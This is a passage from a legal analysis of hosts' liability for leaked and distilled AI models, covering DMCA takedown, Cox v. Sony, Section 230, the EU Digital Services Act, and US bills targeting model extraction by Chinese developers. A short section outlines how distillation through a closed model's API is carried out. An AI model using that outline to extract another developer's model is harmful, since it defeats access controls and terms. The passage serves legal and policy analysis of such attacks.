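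The result can change if someone takes a physical object. A federal court later upheld the conviction of another bank employee, Samarth Agrawal, who had printed secret code and carried the paper home. On the same reasoning, a hard drive containing weights would count as stolen goods if someone took it, but a downloaded copy of the weights would not.

In the English case *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who read an exam paper in advance had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information was not property that could be stolen. A host that receives only a digital copy of the weights is therefore unlikely to be handling stolen goods. Germany has a specific offence of passing on data that someone else obtained illegally, with a maximum sentence of three years. It requires intent to profit or cause harm, and does not apply to data that are already generally accessible.

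The UK's National Security Act 2023 could reach a host more directly if a foreign state is involved. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to retain a trade secret or give others access to it without authorisation on behalf of a foreign power. Prosecutors need only prove that the person ought reasonably to have known, from other facts they knew, that their conduct was unauthorised and connected to the foreign power.

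## Notice and takedown, safe harbours and secondary liability

A host that stores millions of users' files could not operate if it were liable for every unlawful upload. Lawmakers have therefore created safe harbours, rules that protect a host from liability for users' material if it meets certain conditions. The usual condition is notice and takedown, which requires the host to remove material that a rights holder reports.

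Safe harbour rules protect companies that handle material chosen by other people. An inference host that picks a leaked model and sells access to it gets little protection, whereas a repository host that stores the same files may be fully protected.

### Section 512(c) and an uploaded model

Congress created the main American safe harbour for copyright in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes it as a bargain in which hosts are protected from most liability and in return help copyright owners deal with infringing customers. Section 512(c) of title 17 of the U.S. Code covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A model that a member of the public uploads to a repository host fits this description. The host does not have to pay damages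 for storing the model if it meets these conditions:

- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, tells users about it and reasonably applies it.
- It has named an agent to receive notices and given the agent's contact details on its website and to the Copyright Office.
- It does not know that the file infringes copyright, and is not aware of facts that make infringement apparent. Once it knows or becomes aware, it removes the file or blocks access expeditiously.
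- It does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.
- It acts expeditiously when it receives a valid notice.

Courts have interpreted the conditions on knowledge and control in hosts' favour. Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the host must know about specific infringing material, and that control means more than the ability to delete it. A repository host therefore does not lose protection just because its staff know that there are leaked models somewhere on the site.

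A model card that openly describes the weights as leaked is harder to assess. Staff who read it know the developer did not permit the release. But the statutory test is whether copyright infringement is apparent, and it is doubtful that anyone owns copyright in weights. The host could reasonably argue that the card revealed a leak but not an infringement. That argument would not work for a folder of the developer's source code in the same repository.

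Section 512 does not require a host to monitor its service or search for infringing files, so scanning uploads with hashes or fingerprints is voluntary. A host must accommodate "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify their works, but only if owners and service providers developed them by broad consensus in an open process across several industries. No fingerprinting method for models appears to have gone through such a process.

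### What a notice must contain

A valid notice is a written message to the host's agent that includes substantially all of the following:

1. The signature of someone authorised to act for the copyright owner.
2. The identity of the copyright work.
3. The identity of the material to be removed, with enough information for the host to find it.
4. The complainant's contact details.
5. A statement that the complainant believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised.
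6. A statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the complainant is authorised to act for the owner.

A link to the repository will usually be enough to find the model. The developer does not have to provide a digest or any evidence that the file is a copy of its model. The penalty of perjury applies to the complainant's authority to act, not to the claim that copyright exists. The host does not have to judge the claim, so the procedure is quick but also easy to use for a weak claim.

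If a notice leaves out important elements, a court ignores it when deciding what the host knew. But if such a notice still identifies the work and the material and gives contact details, it can count against the host unless the host promptly contacts the sender or takes other reasonable steps to help them send a proper notice.

### Removal, counter-notice and restoration

After removing a model, the host must promptly tell the uploader. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith the model was removed by mistake or misidentification. The host sends the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the model unless the complainant goes to court.

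For example, a developer sends a notice on Monday 1 March, and the host blocks the model the next day. The uploader's counter-notice arrives on Monday 8 March. The host must restore the model 10 to 14 business days later, between Monday 22 March and Friday 26 March, unless the developer first tells the host that it has sued the uploader to stop the infringement. A lawful model can therefore be unavailable for about three weeks, and a developer with a good claim must sue within about two weeks of the counter-notice to keep the model offline.

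A counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and telephone number, and their consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. This requirement is likely to deter someone who leaked a model under a pseudonym, but it may also deter an innocent hobbyist who made a derived model and does not want a large company to have their home address. The lack of a counter-notice is therefore only weak evidence that the complaint was right.

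The copyright owner can also, without a judge's approval, ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena requiring the host to identify the uploader. This may be more useful than the removal to a developer tracing a leak, although the host may have only an email address to hand over.

The restoration procedure protects the host from claims by the uploader. A host that refuses to restore a model loses that protection, but the uploader would still need grounds to sue, and most hosts' terms allow them to remove whatever they like.

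### The penalty for false notices

Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees. The uploader, the copyright owner and the host can all sue.

In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold*, a 2004 California case, students had posted leaked internal emails from Diebold, a maker of voting machines, that discussed faults in its products. Diebold sent copyright notices to the companies hosting the emails. The court found that posting some of them was so clearly fair use that Diebold must have known it, and Diebold paid $125,000.

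Developers who claim copyright in weights face less risk of liability for misrepresentation, because the misrepresentation has to be knowing. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a sincere belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable, provided the sender considered fair use. There is no ruling on whether weights qualify for copyright, so a developer can sincerely believe that they do. A notice is riskier for a developer that has told a court or the Copyright Office the opposite, or that complains about a model it has licensed for redistribution.

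### The limit to copyright

Section 512 applies only to claims of copyright infringement. If a developer complains that a model contains its trade secrets, the complaint is not a notice under section 512. Removing the model gives the host no safe harbour against the trade secret claim, and the counter-notice timetable does not apply. The same is true of complaints about personal data, breach of contract or sanctions.

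This gives developers an incentive to describe every leak as copyright infringement, because hosts have staff and forms for copyright notices. Doing so can hurt developers later, because a copyright notice that does not mention secrecy does little to warn the host about a trade secret. A developer with both claims would do better to make both, in separate documents if the host publishes the copyright notices it receives.

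Section 512 protects a host from money awards but not from every court order. A judge can still order the host to block a particular model or close a particular account, after considering the burden on the host and whether an easier step would be just as effective.

### The procedures at GitHub and Hugging Face

GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* follows the statute but adds a step before removal. If a notice concerns only some of the files in a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to delete or change them, and disables the repository if the owner does nothing. Complainants must normally list any forks they want removed. For networks of more than 100 repositories, they can instead rely on a representative sample, as Meta's agent did over LLaMA. GitHub removes personal information from the notices it acts on and then publishes them.

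The extra day suits program code, where the owner can often replace one disputed file and keep the rest of the project. It suits leaked weights less well, because the model may be the only thing in the repository that anyone wants, and people can keep downloading it during that day.

GitHub's separate *Private Information Removal Policy* covers confidential material, such as passwords and access keys, whose publication creates a specific security risk. Model weights do not obviously qualify. A developer with only a trade secret claim would have to rely on GitHub's general terms or a letter to GitHub's lawyers.

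According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, simply let the company remove content at its discretion. In August 2022, it published guidelines for comments but only invited public discussion about how to treat models and datasets. A June 2023 policy covered all three and restricted content that infringes anyone's rights or violates an applicable licence. Under the policy, staff would consider where a model came from and how its developers had handled it.

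Hugging Face's terms provide a route for formal copyright notices, but many complaints start with a reporting form on the model's page. The form opens a public discussion, like the one over Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the uploader and outsiders can respond. The discussion also creates a dated record of what someone told Hugging Face, which a claimant could later use to prove the company's knowledge.

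Because Hugging Face enforces licences under its own policy, a complainant does not have to show that copyright protects the weights. The danger is that the company can enforce terms that no court would. In 2023 it removed a voice model that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. Gorwa and Veale found that staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the underlying software's licence. Hugging Face published a partly redacted request for that removal but none for the removal of a related repository named after Winnie the Pooh. In 2021 GitHub had received requests based on Chinese law about similar Xi Jinping voice software, and apparently refused to remove many of the repositories worldwide.

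By November 2023, Hugging Face's public list contained only ten takedown requests from governments and companies. The list probably undercounts disputes, since a complaint may not appear there if it ends with the uploader deleting a folder.

### *Cox v. Sony*

If a host does not qualify for the safe harbour, the copyright owner still has to prove that the host infringed copyright itself or is secondarily liable, meaning liable for helping or profiting from someone else's infringement. The law on contributory infringement, one form of secondary liability, changed substantially in 2026.

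In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music through BitTorrent. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies 1 billion dollars. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had continued to serve subscribers it knew were infringing.

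The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists the vote as 9 to 0. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices, and his reasoning, as Ochoa quotes and explains it, was as follows:

1. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The Court has recognised some forms of this liability and is reluctant to extend them.
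2. A service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement.
3. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for copying. Or it can show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.
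4. Knowing that some customers will infringe, and failing to stop them, does not prove intent.
5. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Cox was therefore not liable.

The record companies had argued that the DMCA safe harbours would be pointless if providers had no liability to escape. Thomas replied that the safe harbours are only defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes from this that a provider may choose not to comply with them and does not become liable merely by doing so.

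Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without explanation. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help the infringer succeed. In her view, Cox did not meet that test because it could not tell from a notice about a household's connection who in the house, or which neighbour with the password, had shared the music. She warned that the majority's rule made the safe harbours obsolete.

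### A host that keeps serving a reported model

Before *Cox*, a host that ignored a notice about a specific file clearly risked contributory liability, since it could easily have deleted the repository. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the operator of a computer system was contributorily liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and continued to provide access.

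That rule is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. If lower courts apply the new test literally, a general repository host does not become a contributory infringer by leaving a reported model online, because it has not encouraged anyone to copy the model and most of its catalogue is lawful. A site that advertised leaked models as a way to avoid paying their developers would be a contributory infringer. A site offering only leaked models might also count as tailored to infringement.

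Ochoa criticises the majority for treating services like products. Someone who sells a video recorder cannot control what the buyer later does with it, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can act when it learns about a particular infringement. This criticism is stronger for a repository host than for Cox, because the host can remove one file without cutting off a family's internet connection and knows which files people are downloading. Sotomayor's doubts about who was responsible would also be much weaker if a notice named the file and the account. But she wrote for only two justices, and the majority's test does not depend on how easily the provider could have acted.

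Copyright owners are already trying other routes. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California considered the claims of a photographer who had sent more than 100 notices about his pictures and received no response. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* reports that the court let all three copyright theories proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

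The court also accepted that Twitter might have infringed copyright directly. Direct infringement normally requires a deliberate act by the defendant, but the court held that leaving the pictures online after the notices could amount to "active display". *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that a notice cannot turn a user's act into the platform's and that the ruling is inconsistent with Ninth Circuit law. The objection seems sound, because the Ninth Circuit asked in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) whether the defendant had selected the material, instigated the copying or exercised control beyond the general operation of its website, and ignoring a notice is none of these. The *Grecco* ruling is also preliminary, since the court assumed that the photographer's allegations were true. But it gives the developer of a leaked model an argument that *Cox*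 does not directly address.

Vicarious liability is another form of secondary liability, and *Cox* did not change it. It applies to a defendant that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know about the infringement. The Fourth Circuit had rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A repository host that offers free downloads could make a similar argument, unlike a host that takes a share of the payment for each query to a leaked model.

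Damages can be large if a model contains other people's works. American courts can award statutory damages of 750 to 30,000 dollars per work without proof of actual loss, or up to 150,000 dollars per work if the infringement was wilful. For a model that contained 200 eligible books, the range would be 150,000 to 6 million dollars, or up to 30 million for wilful infringement. A developer that owned copyright in its weights could probably claim for only one work, which would limit its statutory damages to 150,000 dollars. It would have to prove its actual losses or the host's profits to get more.

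*Cox* therefore gives repository hosts a better defence if they do not qualify for the safe harbour, but little reason to give it up. Ochoa expects hosts to keep using notice and takedown, because section 512(c) also protects them from direct and vicarious liability. White & Case's *The Cox effect* points out that claimants may ask courts to infer an intent to infringe from a platform's routine services. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, also does not think the ruling lets platforms ignore notices.

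### Section 230 and trade secrets

Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It has no notice and takedown procedure. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), most courts have applied it even when the service knew about the material and left it up.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors could still charge a host with trade secret theft. It also does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property", which is why copyright has its own safe harbour. People generally regard trade secrets as intellectual property, so section 230 may seem to give a host no help with them.

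Section 230 may block federal civil claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, but the DTSA includes a clause under which the Act is not "a law pertaining to intellectual property for purposes of any other Act of Congress". The exception uses almost the same words, so on a literal reading it does not cover DTSA claims.

A federal court in Massachusetts adopted that reading in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018). A beer retailer had sued Glassdoor, a website for reviews of employers, over anonymous posts, and the court dismissed the DTSA claim because section 230 barred it. The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court appears to have decided the point. But the wording of the clause clearly supports the ruling, and it is hard to see what the clause would do if it did not apply to laws such as section 230.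 A developer could still argue that Congress is unlikely to have created a new claim and, in the same law, protected the websites where stolen secrets appear.

Nearly every state has its own trade secret statute, and the federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's intellectual property exception covers state law. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that it covers only federal law. A federal court in Nevada relied on that reading in *Stevo Design v. SBR Marketing* (2013) to dismiss state trade secret claims against a sports betting website over its users' posts. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that the exception includes state law. That case concerned a newsreader's right to control the use of her image, but its reasoning could extend to trade secrets. A host sued in Philadelphia might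 then defeat the federal claim but still face the state one, while a host sued in San Francisco could defeat both.

Section 230 would matter greatly in the earlier example, where a former employee uploads stolen weights on 1 March and the developer warns two hosts on 10 March. The repository host might escape a DTSA claim even if it leaves the file online, because the claim would concern the publication of a file that the employee provided. The inference host chose the model and loads the weights for every answer, so a claim that it used the secret concerns its own conduct and does not treat it as the publisher of someone else's information. Section 230 also does not protect a service from claims over content that it helped to create or develop, and the inference host's answers may count as such content.

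Even a repository host should be cautious about relying on section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which section 230 does not cover. A developer could make the same argument against a host that promotes a leaked model in a trending list. Section 230 also has no effect on a claim in a European court.

### The Digital Services Act

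The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers "illegal content" of every kind, including material that infringes copyright, discloses a trade secret or breaks criminal law, so a developer whose model was stolen can use its notice procedure without claiming copyright infringement.

Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for information it stores at a user's request if it does not actually know the information is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows or becomes aware, it must act expeditiously to remove the information or block access. The exemption does not prevent a court from ordering the host to end an infringement. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), decided under an earlier version of this rule, the Court of Justice held that a company loses the exemption if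 it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the material, for example by promoting particular offers.

Article 8 prohibits general obligations to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity, but a court can still order a host to search for specific material. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed orders to remove statements identical to one already found unlawful, and equivalent statements if the host can find them without making its own assessment. An order to search for a leaked file's digest would easily meet that condition. An order to find every derived model would be harder to justify, because lawful related models can also match and someone would have to examine each result.

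Article 16 requires every hosting service, including small ones and cloud providers, to have an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The form should make it possible for the person reporting to provide:

- a reasoned explanation of why the material is illegal;
- its exact location, such as a web address, and any further information needed to identify it;
- their name and email address, except in reports of certain sexual offences against children;
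- a statement that they believe in good faith that the report is accurate and complete.

A report gives a host knowledge of illegal material if a diligent host could tell from it that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. This favours simple, well-documented claims. If a developer has never released a model and supplies the digest of the stolen file, a dated record of that digest and a police report, the host can probably see that the upload is unlawful. A report that an uploader's model has a correlation of 0.927 with the complainant's would not meet the standard, because the host would have to assess the statistics, the licence and possibly the ownership of the weights.

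Under the DSA, the host must decide on a notice in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the person who submitted it what it decided. If it removes a model, it must give the uploader its reasons. Larger platforms that distribute content to the public must also have an internal complaints system. The DSA has no equivalent of the American timetable under which a model goes back online after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

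Notice and takedown is optional in the United States, but a European host must have a reporting procedure. A host without one can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act (DSA), separately from any liability for the model itself. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and they thought Hugging Face was probably smaller.

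The hosting exemption does not always protect hosts from claims over personal data. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace responsible under data protection law for personal data in its users' advertisements could not rely on the earlier hosting exemption. If a court took the same view of a repository host and personal data inside a model, Article 6 would not protect the host from that claim. However, the Court did not consider model weights, and extending its reasoning to them from an advertisement that names a person would be a large step.

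The DSA does not apply in the UK, but the Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002 give British hosts a similar exemption, which also depends on what they know and whether they act expeditiously. The exemption protects them from damages and criminal penalties but not from injunctions.

### Who falls outside Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive

Some European platforms cannot rely on Article 6 of the DSA in copyright cases. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, an "online content-sharing service provider" itself communicates to the public when it gives access to works that its users upload, so it needs the rights holders' permission. A provider without permission is liable unless it made best efforts to get permission and to keep out works that rights holders had identified, removed reported works, and tried to prevent new uploads of them.

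The definition covers services with a main purpose of storing and giving public access to large amounts of copyright works uploaded by users, which they organise and promote for profit. YouTube is the usual example. The Directive excludes several kinds of service:

- platforms for developing and sharing open-source software;
- non-profit educational and scientific repositories, and non-profit encyclopaedias;
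- online marketplaces;
- cloud services for businesses, and cloud storage for users' own material;
- electronic communications services, such as internet access.

GitHub fits the exclusion for open-source software. Hugging Face has a good argument that it does too, but many of its models have licences that restrict commercial use or forbid certain purposes, and developers disagree about whether such models are open source. Hugging Face also hosts datasets containing many texts and images. Civitai's position is weaker, because it hosts pictures as well as image models and promotes them to a general audience.

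Even a profit-making model host outside the exclusions would meet the definition only if its main purpose involved copyright works. Model weights may not be copyright works. A court could instead consider the books or pictures that some models have memorised, but most model hosts don't exist to give access to those. The UK did not implement Article 17.

### The rules for each kind of host

The table assumes that a member of the public uploaded the model to the repository host, that the inference host chose the model itself, and that a customer installed it on the compute host's machine.

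| Rule | Repository host | Inference host | Compute host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512(c), US copyright | Protects it if it meets the conditions and acts on notices | No protection for a model it chose | Protects storage for the customer on the same conditions |
| Direct copyright infringement | Usually the user's act; *Grecco* suggests a risk after ignored notices | The clearest risk, because it selects and copies the model | Unlikely unless it selects or copies the model itself |
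| Contributory infringement after *Cox* | Needs inducement or a service tailored to infringement | Same test, but the direct claim matters more | Needs inducement or a service tailored to infringement |
| Vicarious infringement | Possible if it earns money directly from the infringing model | Direct claim matters more | Weak if the rent is the same whatever the customer runs |
| Section 230, federal trade secret claim | May block the claim, even after a warning | Probably does not cover its own use of the weights | May block a claim based on publishing the customer's files |
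| Article 6 DSA | Protects it until it knows of the illegality, and afterwards if it acts expeditiously | No protection for a model it chose | Protects storage for the customer on the same conditions |
| Article 16 DSA | Must provide a way to report content | Must provide one for anything it stores for users | Must provide one |
| Article 17 Copyright Directive | Outside if it is an open-source software platform; otherwise uncertain | Outside, because users do not upload the model | Outside if it is a business cloud service |

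A company can lose protection for one part of its service while keeping it for another. An inference host that lets customers upload their own models stores those files at the customers' direction, so section 512(c) and Article 6 can cover that storage, but the host has no protection for the models in its own catalogue. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines is a compute host, but it is also an inference host for any models that its staff select and it offers to customers.

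Repository hosts come closest to the limits of the safe harbour when they do more than store files. American courts allow automatic processing that helps users reach the material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York held that section 512(c) covered converting videos into other formats and showing links to related videos. It left open whether the safe harbour covered clips that YouTube had selected by hand and licensed to another company. The safe harbour should therefore cover automatically converting an uploaded model to a safer file format. Choosing a popular upload for the host's own paid inference service looks much more like the selection and licensing on which the court did not rule.

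Checking uploads by hand can also put a host's safe harbour at risk. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), moderators reviewed users' posts before they appeared. The Ninth Circuit held that if the moderators were acting for the company, the posts might be online at the company's direction rather than the users'. Gorwa and Veale's survey of marketplaces found several that accepted models only through a form or by email. A host that approves each model for quality may struggle to argue that users decided what it stores, although screening only for malware or illegal material should be safer.

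Hugging Face both offered GPT-4chan for download and ran it in its playground. If the files had been leaked weights, section 512(c) would have covered the download but might not have covered the playground. Hugging Face could have argued that the playground was just an automatic way to access a user's file, like YouTube's video player. Unlike a video player, which shows what the user uploaded, the playground ran the model on Hugging Face's machines to generate new text. No court appears to have decided whether that is still storage at the direction of a user.

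## Distilled models, sanctions and export controls

Notice and takedown works best when a rights holder can identify a copied file. A distilled model may contain none, because its maker trained it on another model's answers without access to that model's weights. Private claims against a host are then weak, so the larger risk comes from the US government, which can restrict dealings with the company that made the model.

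### How distillation works

Distillation uses two models, a teacher and a student. In the form that Google researchers described in 2015, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to them. For one token the error is

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose there are three possible tokens. The teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. L is then about 0.99. It falls to its minimum, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

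A closed model's API usually returns only text, so model extraction takes a simpler form:

1. The distiller prepares a large number of prompts, often concentrated on one skill such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning steps if the teacher shows them.
3. It throws away bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains the student to predict each token of the remaining answers, exactly as if people had written them.

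The training software corrects the student's own weights and never uses the teacher's, so the student can have a different size, design and vocabulary.

The distillation that American developers have alleged is also too small in scale to replace ordinary training. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges provide 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 15.5 trillion on which the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model. The answers are more useful in post-training, the later stage that improves a model at particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) and expects barriers to distillation to affect intermediate releases sooner than the large training runs behind new flagship models.

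### What the teacher's developer can claim

Suppose a developer sells access to a closed model on terms that forbid using its answers to train a competing one. A foreign company buys accounts through resellers, collects millions of answers, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. An American host that had no part in this then offers the new model. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) examines four claims against the distiller and finds none of them sufficient alone. All four claims are weaker against the host.

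**Contract.** A distiller that accepted the terms is in breach. But Tiwari points out that a company that routes queries through intermediaries, or buys the answers from a data broker, may have no contract to breach. The host certainly has no contract. American law recognises a claim for inducing someone to break a contract, but the distiller had finished collecting answers before the host became involved.

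Under computer misuse law, someone who uses a valid account within its limits has a good argument that the access was authorised. The developer has a stronger case if it banned the distiller and the distiller came back under false names. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found unauthorised access where Power Ventures carried on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A host that downloads the distilled model's weights has not accessed the developer's computers.

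**Trade secrets.** A single model answer that any customer can buy is not secret. In *Compulife v. Newman*, however, the Eleventh Circuit accepted that a whole database of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could see each quote on a public website. A hacker working for the defendants had scraped 43 million quotes from the site, and the court accepted that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more than any person could. Tiwari thinks this reasoning fits distillation imperfectly, because a paying customer has express permission to send queries, and the answers are not the weights. To win against the host, the developer would also have to prove that the new model discloses or uses the secret and that the host had reason to know this.

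**Copyright in the answers.** Under *Thaler*, an answer that a machine wrote without a human author has no copyright. The major developers' terms also commonly assign any rights in an answer to the customer. Someone who hosts the student model distributes the answers only if the model has memorised them.

The EU's rule on infringing goods may give the developer its best private claim against a host, because the student model would not have to contain the trade secret. But it is unclear whether a download counts as goods, and the developer would also have to show that extraction through a public service was unlawful acquisition.

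Tiwari wants Congress to write a narrow rule aimed at the method and scale of extraction. The bills now in Congress instead use sanctions and trade restrictions.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said networks of resellers had got around the restriction. According to Anthropic, one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of ordinary customers.

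| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The US government took up the accusation in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum alleging "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the same three companies and sent a formal message to Beijing. China's government has rejected the American accusations.

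Anthropic gave a new, much larger figure in September, when it attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu), according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The two figures cover different groups of companies and possibly periods of different length, so they do not show that extraction grew twelvefold. OpenAI separately said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and VOA reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

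Outsiders cannot check the account records behind these figures. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation. An anonymous source with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. This account gives some support to the distillation claims and is less self-interested than a competitor's.

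### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The same month, the White House accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, to make K3. Moonshot denied this and told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture.

The public evidence is indirect and does not connect Fable 5's answers to K3's weights. Anthropic's February figures, if correct, show that Moonshot had extracted answers from earlier Claude models. The September figure and the Reuters source suggest that distillation was a regular part of Moonshot's work.

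The dates make the specific accusation harder to believe. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in the second week of June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls days later, on 12 June, that the model went offline for users worldwide, and that access began to return on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have used the public service only for a few days in June and in July before K3's release. Moonshot usually releases major models about six months apart, so it must have designed K3 and done most of the training before Fable 5 existed.

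Collecting the answers might take only a few days, since 3.4 million exchanges spread across 20,000 accounts come to 170 per account, or about 57 a day for three days. Moonshot would then have had to filter the answers, train on them and test the result within weeks. That is conceivable for a last round of post-training but could not explain most of K3's ability. Extraction from older Claude models would fit the timeline better, but the White House named Fable 5.

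American hosts had been offering Kimi models for a year by then. Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI served Kimi K2 after its release in July 2025, and Amazon added Kimi K2 Thinking to its Bedrock service that December. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5. A White House accusation does not by itself oblige any of these companies to stop. At least one American host served an accused developer's model after the accusation. Prime Intellect was serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when an intruder replaced the model in November 2026, nine months after Anthropic accused DeepSeek.

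### How H.R. 8283 and S. 5252 define extraction

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties later introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252), or BLADE Act.

Both bills define a model extraction attack in almost the same way. It is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, if at least one of these conditions also applies:

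- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

The government may infer the purpose from the circumstances, such as the volume and timing of the queries, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development timeline. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack. The owner must be a US person, so distilling a closed model from Mistral would not count as an attack.

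The third condition makes the definition very broad because it requires no fraud and sets no minimum number of queries. Under the definition's literal wording, a French student who trained a small model on 500 of Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would have carried out a model extraction attack. She would also become a "person of concern", because that term includes any foreign person who conducts one. The government would be unlikely to pursue her, but the consequences of an official finding under S. 5252 are mostly mandatory.

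| | H.R. 8283 as introduced | S. 5252 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies attackers | State Department, within 180 days | Commerce Department, within 180 days |
| Public list of attackers | On the State Department's website for up to five years | On the Commerce Department's website |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add them | Commerce must add them |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
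| Waiver | None, as sanctions are optional | The President may waive either measure after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

The House bill's Entity List provision has a gap. Read literally, it requires the committee to vote only on attackers identified in the routine assessments that follow the first one. A company identified in the first assessment would therefore appear on the public list and could face sanctions, but the bill would not require a vote on adding it to the Entity List. The committee must vote within 210 days of the bill's enactment, and the first assessment can take 180 of those days.

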